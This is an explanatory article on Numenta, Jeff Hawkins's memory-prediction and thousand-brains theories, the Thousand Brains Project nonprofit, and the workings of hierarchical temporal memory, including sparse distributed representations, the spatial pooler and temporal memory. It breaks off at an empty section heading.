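# Numenta, the Thousand Brains Theory and the Thousand Brains Project

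## What is Numenta, and what did it set out to do?

Numenta is a privately held company in Redwood City, California, that studies how the brain produces intelligence and builds AI software based on what it finds. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, started it in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. The company focuses on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which is about 2.5 mm thick in humans and handles perception, language and planning. Numenta's attempt to build machines that learn by moving and sensing became a separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, in January 2025.

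Hawkins says Numenta was founded to reverse-engineer the neocortex and to use its principles to advance AI. Many AI researchers take loose inspiration from the brain, but Numenta chose to follow it more strictly. "We constrain ourselves to the brain and use it as a road map," the company's Christy Maver told TDWI (2016), reasoning that the brain is the only example of an intelligent system that everyone accepts. That shows a physical system can be intelligent, but not that copying the brain is the shortest way to build one. As Katyanna Quach noted in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (2024), mainstream neural networks advanced by growing larger while looking less and less like brains.

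### The founders

Hawkins studied electrical engineering at Cornell and then joined GRiD Systems, where he created one of the first successful tablet computers, the GRiDPad. In 1992 he founded Palm Computing, which produced the PalmPilot and the Graffiti handwriting system. He later founded Handspring, maker of the Treo smartphone, with his Palm colleagues Dubinsky and Ed Colligan. The Computer History Museum made him a Fellow in 2026 for this work (*Jeff Hawkins*).

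Neuroscience was Hawkins's older interest. In 2002 he set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, which he directed until 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jeff Hawkins*; it is now part of the University of California, Berkeley. Numenta followed in 2005. Dubinsky had been chief executive of Palm and Handspring and took the same post at Numenta, according to Twilio's *Donna Dubinsky*. George did important early development work and later left to co-found another AI company, Vicarious, according to Carboncopies.

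### The neocortex and Mountcastle's proposal

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses. It takes in signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own pulses along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. The stronger the synapse, the more a pulse in the first neuron affects the second. Brains learn largely by changing the strength of synapses, and by growing and losing them.

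A slice of neocortex under the microscope shows bands, which anatomists number from layer 1 at the surface to layer 6 at the bottom. The layers differ in their types of neuron, the density of those neurons, and their connections. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes the main connections. Sensory signals pass through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and arrive mainly in layer 4. Layer 3 sends output to other regions of the neocortex. Some cells in layer 5 send signals to parts of the brain that control movement, and layer 6 connects back to the thalamus and to other regions.

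Neurons also form cortical columns, which run at right angles through all the layers of the neocortex. A column is some 300 to 600 micrometres across, and its neurons respond to the same patch of sensory input, such as one small area of skin. The neighbouring column responds to a different or partly overlapping area. In Mark Ellingsen's forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, the Thousand Brains Project estimates that a column has about 100,000 neurons and a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns, or 15 billion neurons in all.

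Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, described columns in 1957 after recording from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. In a 1978 essay, he observed that the neocortex looks broadly alike across regions, whether they serve sight, touch or language. He proposed that all of it therefore runs the same basic operation, repeated in column after column. On this view, a region processes vision because it gets input from the eyes, and it would process sound if it got input from the ears instead.

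All of Numenta's work depends on that proposal. If one circuit underlies every function of the neocortex, understanding a single column is enough to understand the principle of the whole, and a company with about twenty employees can reasonably attempt that. It would not be enough if different regions compute different things. Neuroscientists still dispute how uniform columns are, and whether they are functional units at all.

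### How networks learn

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which plays the part of a synapse's strength. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, stacks many layers of units and finds good weights by backpropagation. The network first produces an output for some example. A formula then measures the error, *E*, between that output and the desired one. Working from the last layer back to the first, the algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much *E* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

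*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. The correction to a weight in the first layer depends on all the layers above it, so the calculation is global.

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both its ends are active together. In the simplest form of Hebbian learning, the change in weight is η × *x* × *y*, where η is the learning rate and *x* and *y* are the activities of the two neurons. The rule is local and needs no error signal from elsewhere in the network, which makes it easier to imagine in living tissue. Its weakness is that it only records what occurs together and does not steer a deep stack of layers towards a correct answer. Hawkins and colleagues list the use of local updates instead of backpropagation through an entire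 network as one of the three main differences between their approach and deep learning.

The choice of rule matters for continual learning, learning new things in sequence without losing what was learned before. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), the computer architect Doug Burger recalled an example from Hawkins's first book. A man fixes an uneven step on his basement stairs. He stumbles the next time he goes down, is only a little off balance the time after that, and by the fourth trip the new step feels normal. Subutai Ahmad, a computer scientist and long-time leader at Numenta, replied that people make such updates without disturbing everything else they know.

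Standard networks do this badly. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a small network trained to add one to other digits forgot those sums as it learned to add two. This happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights, and when the training data contain only the new task, the error *E* includes no penalty for getting worse at the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers commonly avoid it by mixing old examples in with the new, or by training a model all at once and then keeping its weights fixed. Numenta's researchers have tried to solve it by changing the learning rule. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay, Knudstrup et al., 2025) attributes their software's continual learning to Hebbian-like updates that change only a small part of what it has stored.

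### Five phases of work

Hawkins set out the first version of his ideas before Numenta existed. *On Intelligence* (2004) presented the memory-prediction framework, in which the neocortex stores patterns and uses them constantly to predict what comes next.

Numenta spent its first decade turning that framework into software. It developed hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a family of cortex-inspired algorithms for learning and predicting sequences. In March 2007, the company made its first toolkit, the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing (NuPIC), available as a "research release" (Modha, 2007).

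The thousand-brains theory took shape in papers from 2017 and 2019 and in Hawkins's second book, *A Thousand Brains* (2021). It holds that every cortical column learns models of whole objects through movement, and that columns vote to agree on what is being sensed. HTM had dealt mainly with sequences that arrive from outside, but in the new theory a column also has to take the sensor's movement into account.

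From about 2019, Numenta also applied lessons from the brain to conventional deep networks, above all the fact that only a small share of neurons is active at any moment. This work led to a commercial product in September 2023 that runs large language models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. The company called it NuPIC, a name it had given to unrelated software sixteen years earlier. In Numenta's launch announcement, Ahmad, then chief executive, called the new product "the only platform based on the Thousand Brains Theory". That description is a stretch, because the product runs transformers, the standard architecture of language models, and the staff of the Thousand Brains Project hold that such models and the neocortex work on fundamentally different principles.

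The last phase is the Thousand Brains Project, an effort to build AI directly on the theory. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes its first system, Monty, named after Mountcastle.

### The project leaves the company

In May 2024, before the code was public, the Gates Foundation committed $2,690,496 over 24 months through its Global Health division. The grant record, Gates Foundation's *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), gives the purpose as a scalable AI platform based on the theory, for affordable uses in the health systems of low- and middle-income countries and beyond. Hawkins told Quach that the foundation had approached Numenta because it saw limits in current AI and thought systems that learn through sensing and movement could help in global health. Bill Gates had reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021.

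Numenta released the project's code in November 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It had already placed its relevant patents under a non-assert pledge, a promise not to enforce them against people working on this approach. The older HTM forum stayed open, and the project's community manager warned its members in *Numenta's New Open-Source Community & First Video Releases* that the new work differed from HTM in many ways. The licence sets no limits on use, but Ahmad told Reuters that the company would watch closely how others used the technology (Stephen Nellis, *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*).

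Two months later the project became an independent nonprofit. Numenta announced in January 2025 that Viviane Clay, who had directed the project inside the company, would lead it as executive director with a team of seven full-time employees. Hawkins became the nonprofit's research adviser and joined its board, while keeping his seat on Numenta's board.

The staff gave several reasons for the move in the Thousand Brains Project's announcement. A nonprofit could pursue the research without commercial distractions and choose board members who shared its goals, and no corporation could buy it and shelve the work. Funding was another reason, because a single organisation had to satisfy both investors in Numenta's existing technology and funders of open research, who usually want different things.

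The nonprofit's backers now include the South Korean government. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge support from Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy and the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology, through a programme for international research cooperation. They don't state the amount. They also thank the Gates Foundation, the nonprofit and Numenta, which is funded by independent investors and venture capitalists. The 24-month Gates grant ended around May 2026. Because the paper was first submitted in 2025, before the grant ended, the acknowledgement doesn't show that the foundation renewed it, and the project's present income is uncertain.

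In the first quarter of 2026, the team hired a software engineer, merged 197 sets of changes into Monty's code and built a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, according to Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026). It also finished the public code for an application to ultrasound. A job-board profile, Tech Jobs for Good's *Thousand Brains Project*, puts the staff at 10 to 24 people, all working remotely.

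### Numenta in 2026

The company kept the other half of the dual mission. Hawkins said in January 2025 that Numenta applies its neuroscience to improve AI based on deep learning, while the nonprofit builds a new kind of AI based on sensing and movement. Ahmad told Microsoft Research in March 2026 that the brain runs on very little energy, and that Numenta is trying to use ideas from the brain to make AI much more efficient.

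It is less clear who runs the company now. Numenta's press releases of November 2024 and January 2025 list Ahmad as chief executive. The podcast's byline on the Microsoft Research site in March 2026 lists him as chief technology officer, and the accompanying biography describes him as leading neuroscience-inspired AI research at Numenta. Either someone else has taken over as chief executive or the byline is wrong, and none of these sources names a successor. Dubinsky's biography describes her as a former chief executive, so it gives no sign that she has returned to the role.

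The relationship between the two organisations is better documented, although secondary accounts confuse it. The Computer History Museum describes the nonprofit as "at Numenta" and led by Hawkins. Clay, who actually leads it, wrote in Ellingsen's thread that the project is no longer part of Numenta and that she does not speak for the company. The two remain connected through Hawkins's seats on both boards, the patent pledge and Numenta's acknowledged support for the research.

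## What did On Intelligence say the neocortex does?

Numenta's founding theory goes back to April 1986, when Hawkins was a graduate student at Berkeley. He wondered what would happen if a blue coffee cup he had never seen appeared in his office. He would notice it at once, without checking the room item by item. He concluded that his brain must already have been predicting what he would see, and that the cup would stand out because it broke a prediction. Hawkins and Blakeslee developed this idea into the memory-prediction framework in *On Intelligence*, which said that the neocortex works as a memory rather than a computer.

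Hawkins argued that the brain retrieves answers from memory because neurons are too slow to calculate them. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and reset. A person can tell whether a photograph contains a cat in half a second or less, which leaves time for a chain of at most a hundred neurons. Hawkins claimed that no computer could work out the answer in a hundred steps, however many processors it had. His arithmetic is right, but his conclusion was too strong. Software now recognises cats by passing a picture through a few dozen layers of a neural network, and each layer is one step in which many units work in parallel. The network's weights could be called a memory, but that would leave little difference between retrieving an answer and computing it.

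### Four properties of cortical memory

Hawkins names four ways in which the neocortex's memory differs from a computer's. The first is that it stores sequences of patterns, where a pattern is the set of nerve fibres firing together at one moment. People can say the alphabet forwards but struggle to say it backwards, and they can't bring a whole song to mind at once. Touch also depends on sequences, which play out over fractions of a second. Someone whose hand lies still in a bucket of gravel can't tell that it's gravel until they move their fingers. Hawkins uses "sequence" loosely, to include patterns that tend to occur together in no fixed order. The eyes jump about three times a second, so a person looking at a face may see eye, eye, nose, mouth, and a moment later mouth, eye, nose, eye, and Hawkins counts both as the same sequence.

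Recall is auto-associative, meaning that part of a pattern brings back the whole. A parent who sees a child's shoes sticking out from behind the curtains pictures the child. Researchers had already built artificial memories of this kind by feeding the output of a network's units back in as input. Such a network retrieves the stored original when given a damaged pattern. If the feedback is delayed, each pattern retrieves the next one, so a few notes are enough to recall a tune. Hawkins proposed that cortical columns form a circuit of this type.

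The artificial versions could not handle variation. If a researcher stores a face made of black and white dots in a network and then moves every dot five pixels to the left, the network fails to recognise the face, though a person would hardly notice the change. Hawkins argues that the neocortex stores relationships and leaves out the details, in what he calls an invariant representation. People remember a melody as the intervals between its notes, so they recognise it in any key.

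Recordings from the visual cortex fit this account. In V1, the first visual area to receive signals from the eyes, a cell might respond to an edge at one angle in one tiny part of the view, and its activity is likely to change with each eye movement. In IT, an area several stages later, some cells keep firing as long as a face is anywhere in view.

Finally, the neocortex stores patterns in a hierarchy of regions. Lower regions hold small parts, such as letters, and higher regions hold combinations, such as words and phrases. Larger patterns can share parts, so someone who memorises two speeches needs to store only one copy of each word that occurs in both. The same memory of a speech can also be used to recite it or type it, because the paths for speaking and typing separate only near the bottom of the hierarchy.

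### How the neocortex predicts

According to Hawkins, a region of neocortex classifies its inputs, learns which classes follow one another, and uses the sequence to classify ambiguous inputs. He compares it to a person sorting slips of coloured paper into labelled buckets. The sorter notices that the sequence red, red, green, purple, orange, green keeps coming up. If the slip that should be orange is halfway between red and orange, the sorter puts it in the orange bucket.

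Once a region recognises a sequence, it sends a constant pattern of firing to the region above. Hawkins calls this pattern the sequence's "name". The higher region looks for sequences among the names it receives and sends down its prediction of the next name. Activity therefore changes quickly at the bottom of the hierarchy and slowly at the top. An input that fits no expected sequence travels upwards until it reaches a region that can fit it into a sequence of its own, and that region sends a new prediction down. If no region can account for the input, it reaches the hippocampus, which Hawkins puts at the top of the hierarchy. The hippocampus lies beneath the neocortex and is essential for forming new memories.

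An invariant memory is too general to predict a particular sensation, so a region has to combine it with the latest details. Suppose the next interval in a melody is a fifth and the last note was D. The prediction from above partly activates the columns for every fifth, including C–G, D–A and E–B. The input from below partly activates the columns for every interval that involves D. Only the column for D–A receives both signals, so the region predicts an A.

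Hawkins assigned these steps to the layers of the neocortex. Cells in layers 2 and 3 send a region's result upwards. Predictions leave layer 6 of the higher region and spread across layer 1 of the lower one. Layer 1 also receives a delayed signal through the thalamus showing which columns have just been active, so it carries both the name of the tune and the current place in it. Cells in layers 2, 3 and 5 have dendrites in layer 1. When input from below makes a column fire, Hebbian learning strengthens the active synapses on those dendrites. Eventually the pattern in layer 1 can make the cells fire before the input arrives, and this early firing is the prediction.

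Hawkins was guessing about parts of the circuit. He wrote that too little was known to say exactly how a region keeps a name constant, and he offered his favourite among several possible mechanisms. The theory also requires that signals arriving far out on a neuron's dendrites make the neuron fire. Most neuroscientists thought such feedback had only a minor influence, but Hawkins relied on newer models in which two neighbouring synapses on a thin, distant dendrite could have a large effect if pulses reached them at almost the same time.

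### The altered door

The book's best-known argument for constant prediction is a thought experiment. A visitor secretly changes someone's front door while they are out, perhaps by moving the knob an inch, replacing a hollow door with solid oak, making the hinges squeak or adding a window. Hawkins says the owner would notice any of a thousand such changes within seconds of coming home.

Hawkins explains this by proposing that all regions of the neocortex predict their next input at the same time, and that attention goes to whichever prediction fails. He sees this as the only alternative to the explanation a programmer might give, in which the brain checks the door against a database of all its properties. He rejects the database because nobody could list all the properties in advance, and because the brain would need a similar list for every other object. Nothing known about neurons suggests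 that they work this way, and by his estimate they would take twenty minutes to run the check.

The door example alone doesn't show that neurons fire in advance of a sensation, because the brain could detect the change by comparing the sensation with memory after it arrives. Hawkins's examples of missing sensations are better evidence. A person who misses a stair is alarmed when the foot feels nothing at the expected height, and people notice a droning noise when it stops. In these cases a missing input causes the surprise, so the brain must have had some expectation of when it was due.

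Hawkins also overstated how reliably people notice changes. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, about half the people giving directions to a stranger failed to notice when someone else took the stranger's place. This suggests that the brain predicts some details and ignores many others. It doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the owner has used the door for years, while the people giving directions had only just met the stranger.

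### Why prediction and not behaviour?

Hawkins wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on what a system does. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. Hawkins thought AI programmers and neural-network researchers had both followed Turing in judging systems by their outputs. But a person can understand a story while reading it silently, or think while lying in the dark, without doing anything that would show it to an observer.

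Hawkins and Blakeslee conclude that "prediction, not behavior, is the proof of intelligence." Hawkins supported this view with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters to answer questions about a story. His written answers convince a Chinese speaker outside the room, although he understands none of them. Hawkins agreed with Searle that no understanding takes place, but added that the room would understand if it had a memory like the neocortex's and could predict the next characters and the next events in the story.

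Hawkins considers the objection that behaviour, not prediction, should be what makes animals intelligent, because they survive by what they do. He accepts that behaviour decides survival, but replies that complex behaviour came before the neocortex. Reptiles hunt, hide and mate without one. In mammals, the neocortex at first made better use of actions the old brain could already perform. A rat in a maze walks and sniffs much as a lizard does, but it remembers where the cheese was and which turn led there.

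His second reply is that prediction and behaviour are closely linked. What an animal senses depends largely on how it moves, so it can't predict one without the other. Hawkins also says that predictions cause movements, so that when the neocortex predicts the sight of a raised arm, the prediction sets off the commands that raise it. In a talk covered by the McGill Reporter, he described internal prediction as the output of the neocortex and said that this prediction leads to intelligent behaviour.

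These replies explain how prediction could have evolved and why it is useful, but they don't give a way to test for intelligence without looking at behaviour. In the door experiment, an observer learns that the prediction failed only because the owner hesitates or says something. Brain recordings could reveal predictions directly, but only to a researcher who already knew which activity to look for. The definition may also include more than Hawkins intended. Developers train today's language models to predict the next piece of text, and prediction is one of the two conditions he set for the room. To exclude these models, he has to rely on the other condition, a memory like that of the neocortex.

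### What was new in 2004?

The idea that brains predict is older than On Intelligence, and Hawkins did not claim it as his own. In the 1860s the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain fills in what the senses leave out. The book credits Donald MacKay, who argued in 1956 that an intelligent machine should generate internal responses to match its input. It also mentions Rajesh Rao, David Mumford and Stephen Grossberg as theorists of feedback and prediction.

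The closest precedent is the predictive-coding model that Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. Each level of their network sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below, and the lower level sends back only what the prediction missed. After training on photographs of natural scenes, some of the model's units behaved like certain cells in V1, which respond less to a long line than to a short one. In the model, this happens because edges in natural scenes tend to continue, so a long line is easier to predict from its surroundings and leaves a smaller error.

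In both theories, predictions pass down and surprises pass up. But in Hawkins's version a region that predicts successfully still sends up the name of its sequence, while in Rao and Ballard's it sends almost nothing. Their 1999 network also predicted parts of a still image from the whole, whereas Hawkins was mainly concerned with predicting what happens next. Rao and Ballard supported their theory with equations and a simulation that reproduced known recordings, which Hawkins did not have. His contribution was to combine stored sequences, feedback and Mountcastle's idea of a uniform neocortex in one account, and to define intelligence as prediction.

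### The first working model

Numenta's co-founder Dileep George saw that the framework could be expressed as Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities as evidence arrives. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Invariant Pattern Recognition in the Visual Cortex* (George and Hawkins, 2005) applied this to vision. Its model learned how patterns change when objects move and stored the likely changes as sequences at each level of its hierarchy. It grouped patterns that followed one another closely in time, on the assumption that they came from the same object.

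George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, set out the mathematics and mapped it onto the layers of the neocortex. By then they called the approach hierarchical temporal memory, a name Numenta kept for the quite different algorithms that followed. The model is a tree of identical units called nodes. Each node stores "coincidence patterns", which record what its child nodes detect at the same time, and Markov chains, which describe sequences by the probability that one pattern will follow another.

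A node first works out how well each of its patterns fits the current input by multiplying the relevant messages from its children. If one child gives its part of the pattern a score of 0.8 and another gives its part 0.5, the pattern scores 0.4. The node then takes account of what came before:

*α*ₜ(*i*, *g*) = *L*ₜ(*i*) × Σⱼ *P*(*i* | *j*, *g*) × *α*ₜ₋₁(*j*, *g*)

Here *L*ₜ(*i*) is the score of pattern *i* at time *t*, and *P*(*i* | *j*, *g*) is the probability that *i* follows pattern *j* in sequence *g*. The result, *α*, is high only if the pattern fits the input and follows from the previous step. The node adds *α* over all the patterns in a sequence and sends the total to its parent as its confidence in that sequence. These totals serve the same purpose as the names in the 2004 book. The parent sends back its own confidence in each sequence, and the node uses it to revise its belief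 about what is present.

The equations left out some of what the book had described. In the basic model, feedback changes a node's own belief but not the message it sends upwards, so an expectation from above can't correct what higher nodes receive. Each sequence also advances one step per clock tick, so the model can follow it only at a fixed speed. George and Hawkins sketched fixes for both problems.

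George and Hawkins report that such networks recognised objects in greyscale images despite variation, identified speakers by their voices, and learned a model of human movement from unlabelled motion-capture data. Other groups used them to search image collections and to analyse the security of power systems. The number of stored patterns could vary widely with reasonable results, although George and Hawkins had no good rule for choosing it. They list these applications as successes without accuracy figures, so the list shows that the framework could become working software but not how well that software compared with other methods.

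### What Hawkins kept and what he replaced

Hawkins still held much of this framework in 2019. In an interview with Lex Fridman that year, he called the evidence for a single cortical algorithm overwhelming and again objected that theories of vision ignored time. Prediction also remained central to his account of the neocortex.

The biggest change to the theory since On Intelligence concerns where the brain recognises whole objects. In 2004 Hawkins already argued that every region of the visual hierarchy forms invariant representations, not only the top, as the standard view held. But each region could form them only from the input it received. A patch of V1 receives input from a tiny part of the view, so it could learn edges and other simple features, but only IT could recognise a face. A single column represented one item, such as the musical interval D–A.

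In the thousand-brains theory, by contrast, a single column can learn a whole object, even though it senses only a small part at a time, because it tracks where its sensor is on the object. The 2004 framework did not include these locations. In it, the neocortex could use the body's movements to make predictions, but an object was still defined as a set of patterns that tend to follow one another. In the newer theory, the hierarchy no longer has its original role of assembling whole objects from their parts. Hawkins and colleagues proposed a different role for it in their 2025 paper.

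## How does hierarchical temporal memory learn sequences?

In 2010 Numenta replaced George's probability-based networks with new algorithms modeled more closely on the biology of neurons. Numenta's *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011) describes them in enough detail for a programmer to implement them. An HTM system takes in a stream of data, such as regular temperature readings, and predicts at each step what will come next. It learns from each reading as it arrives, so it needs no separate training phase.

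An encoder turns each reading into a string of bits, and the spatial pooler turns those bits into a sparse pattern of fixed size. Temporal memory then learns which patterns follow one another. Numenta's researchers added a small conventional classifier at the end to get an ordinary number back out.

### Sparse distributed representations

HTM stores everything as sparse distributed representations (SDRs), long strings of bits in which only a few are active (set to 1). A typical SDR has 2,048 bits, of which 40 (about 2%) are active. Each active bit carries some meaning, so two SDRs that share active bits represent similar things.

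The number of possible SDRs with *n* bits and *w* active ones is *C*(*n*, *w*), the number of ways to choose *w* items from *n*. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives this number as 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ for SDRs of the typical size, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

HTM doesn't need an exact match to recognise a stored pattern. It counts the active bits that two patterns share and accepts a match if the count reaches a threshold, θ. With a threshold of 20, it still recognises a pattern after noise has moved half of the 40 active bits. The risk is that an unrelated pattern will reach the threshold by chance. For random patterns, the probability is:

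*P*(false match) = [Σ *C*(*w*, *b*) × *C*(*n* − *w*, *w* − *b*)] / *C*(*n*, *w*), summed over *b* from θ to *w*

Here *b* is the number of shared bits. The first term counts the ways to pick *b* of the stored pattern's active bits, and the second counts the ways to place the remaining *w* − *b* bits elsewhere. Suppose an SDR has 20 bits with 3 active, and two shared bits count as a match. A pattern that shares exactly two bits combines one of 3 possible pairs from the stored pattern with one of the 17 other bits, which gives 3 × 17 = 51 patterns. One more pattern shares all three bits. There are 1,140 possible patterns, so the chance of a false match is 52/1,140, or about 4.6%.

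At realistic sizes the chance almost disappears:

| Bits (*n*) | Active bits (*w*) | Threshold (θ) | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 4.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 14,587 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2,048 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Two random patterns of the largest size share fewer than one active bit on average. They would share 8 bits only about once in 2 million comparisons, and sharing 20 would be far less likely.

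These figures apply only to unrelated patterns. HTM is designed to give similar inputs overlapping SDRs, which match far more often than the formula predicts. This helps when the system should treat the inputs alike but causes errors when it should tell them apart.

An SDR can also store several patterns at once. A system combines them by setting every bit that is active in any of them, and can later check whether a given pattern is in the combined set. Ten patterns of the typical size turn on about 18% of the bits, and the chance that all 40 active bits of an unrelated pattern fall among them is below 10⁻²⁹. With 80 patterns, nearly 80% of the bits are on and the chance rises to roughly 1 in 10,000. HTM uses this to make many predictions at the same time.

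### A neuron that can predict

A unit in a standard neural network adds up its weighted inputs and turns the total into an output. In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, Hawkins and Ahmad (2015) argued that this leaves out most of what a real neuron does. They based their model on the pyramidal cell, the most common excitatory neuron (one that makes others more likely to fire) in the neocortex. A pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses. Several hundred are proximal, or close to the cell body, and have a relatively strong influence on whether the cell fires. Most of the others are distal, far out on the dendrites, and a single one has almost no effect on the cell body.

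Distal synapses matter when they act together. If 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses become active within a few milliseconds, they trigger a local pulse in the dendrite called an NMDA spike. This raises the voltage in the cell body, usually by too little to make the cell fire. The rise can last 50 to 200 milliseconds, according to Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*

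Each segment of an HTM neuron's distal dendrites detects patterns independently. When enough of its synapses are active, the segment puts the cell into a "predictive state". This doesn't make the cell fire, but if proximal input then arrives, the cell fires sooner than its neighbours and stops them from firing.

In On Intelligence, distal signals made cells fire before the input arrived. Numenta's 2011 document still compared the predictive state to a slow, steady rate of firing. By 2015, Hawkins and Ahmad described prediction as a change in a cell's voltage that doesn't make it fire, which fits the evidence on NMDA spikes better.

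In the model, different distal dendrites make different kinds of prediction. Basal dendrites, which spread out near the cell body, receive signals mostly from nearby cells and predict the next input. Apical dendrites, which reach up towards layer 1, receive feedback from other regions and can prepare the cells for every element of an expected sequence at once.

A segment can recognise a large pattern from a small sample of it. Hawkins and Ahmad consider 200,000 cells, of which 2,000 are active at any moment. If a segment connects to just 10 of the 2,000 cells in a pattern and needs all 10 to be active, a random pattern will trigger it with a probability of 9.8 × 10⁻²¹. With 20 synapses and the same threshold, the segment still works if half of those cells fall silent, and the chance of error is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. (Their main text misprints this as 10⁻¹⁸, but their table and the formula agree on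 10⁻¹⁵.)

At 20 synapses per pattern, a neuron with 6,000 synapses could recognise about 300 patterns. Synapses for different patterns can share a segment. With six patterns and 120 synapses on one segment, the chance of a false match is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ at a threshold of 10 and 1.7 × 10⁻¹² at a threshold of 15.

### Encoders

The encoder does the job of a sense organ. *Encoding Data for HTM Systems* (Purdy, 2016) compares it to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear where each hair cell responds to a range of frequencies. The ranges of neighbouring cells overlap, so two similar pitches excite many of the same cells.

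Purdy's example encodes outdoor temperatures from 0 to 100°F. The designer divides the range into 100 buckets and chooses 21 active bits, which requires 100 + 21 − 1 = 120 bits in total. A reading of 72°F falls into bucket 72 and turns on 21 consecutive bits starting at position 72. A reading of 73°F shares 20 of those bits, and 93°F shares none. Anything above 100°F gets the same code as 100°F.

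A more flexible version uses a hash function, a formula that scatters its outputs but always gives the same output for the same input. The function picks each bucket's bits from anywhere in the string, so the range of values has no fixed limit. Unrelated values may share a bit or two by chance, but this does little harm. Other encoders represent the change since the last reading, or wrap around so that Saturday's bits overlap with Sunday's.

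An encoder must always give the same input the same code, or the sequences already in memory would become useless. Purdy warns against encoders that adapt to the data. Every code must also have the same total number of bits and roughly the same share of active bits, with at least 20 bits active.

The encoder therefore does not learn, and a person has to decide in advance which inputs count as similar. If the designer encodes a sound's pitch but not its loudness, later parts of the system cannot recover the loudness. This limits how far HTM copies the brain's ability to find structure for itself.

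### The spatial pooler

The spatial pooler works with mini-columns. In the neocortex, a mini-column is a vertical strand of 80 to 100 neurons, about 30 micrometres across, which is much narrower than a cortical column. In HTM, it is a stack of cells, often 32, that all receive the same proximal input. A typical HTM network has 2,048 mini-columns.

Each mini-column has a set of potential synapses to the encoder's bits, each with a "permanence" between 0 and 1 that represents how far it has grown. In *The HTM Spatial Pooler*, Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2017) tested a version in which a synapse works if its permanence is at least 0.5. Working synapses all have the same strength, so a higher permanence only makes a synapse slower to disappear.

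For each input, the pooler scores every mini-column *i*:

*o*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ × (number of working synapses from active input bits)

The mini-columns then compete, and the 2% with the highest scores become active. With 2,048 mini-columns, about 40 become active however many input bits were on, so the SDR stays about the same size. Each active mini-column then adjusts its synapses by a Hebbian rule. Permanence rises by 0.1 for synapses from active input bits and falls by 0.02 for the rest, so the mini-column responds more strongly when a similar input returns.

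On its own, this rule would let a few mini-columns win too often while others never won at all. The factor *b*ᵢ, called boosting, corrects for this:

*b*ᵢ = exp[−β × (*a*ᵢ − *a*)]

Here *a*ᵢ is how often the mini-column has been active over roughly the last 1,000 inputs, *a* is the average for its neighbours, and β sets the strength of the correction. With β at 100 and an average of 2%, the correction multiplies the score of a mini-column that is never active by *e*², or about 7.4, and cuts the score of one that is active 4% of the time to about 14% of its original value.

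Cui and colleagues trained a pooler with 1,024 mini-columns on 100 random inputs. About 30% of the mini-columns responded to none of the inputs before training, but afterwards nearly all were active about 2% of the time. After 40 passes through the data, changing 40% of an input's active bits no longer affected the output. Boosting also mattered on real data from New York taxi demand, where a pooler that learned without it helped prediction about as much as an untrained one.

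### Temporal memory

The spatial pooler's output depends only on the current input. Temporal memory adds context by choosing which cells fire within the active mini-columns. At each step it works as follows:

1. In each active mini-column, any cells already in the predictive state fire and silence the others. If the mini-column has no predicted cell, all its cells fire, which Numenta's engineers call bursting.
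2. Every cell in the network checks its segments. If any segment has enough working synapses from cells that have just fired (the threshold is around 15), the cell enters the predictive state for the next step.
3. The network adjusts its synapses according to which predictions came true.

A correct prediction strengthens the segment that made it. The segment's synapses from cells that were active just before gain permanence, and its other synapses lose a little. When a mini-column bursts, the algorithm chooses the cell whose segment came closest to predicting the input to learn the new transition, and strengthens that segment. If no segment came close, a cell grows a new one and connects it to a sample of the cells that were active just before. When a segment predicts an input that doesn't come, its synapses lose a little permanence.

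As in other Hebbian learning, all these changes are local and depend only on activity at the segment and its cell. Temporal memory stores a new transition mostly on new segments and leaves old ones alone, which protects earlier learning. But it can't use a stored transition if the patterns in it no longer occur, which can happen when the spatial pooler changes. When Cui and colleagues switched their spatial pooler to a completely different set of inputs, boosting gradually reassigned its mini-columns and it forgot the first set.

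### How the network tells ABCD from XBCY

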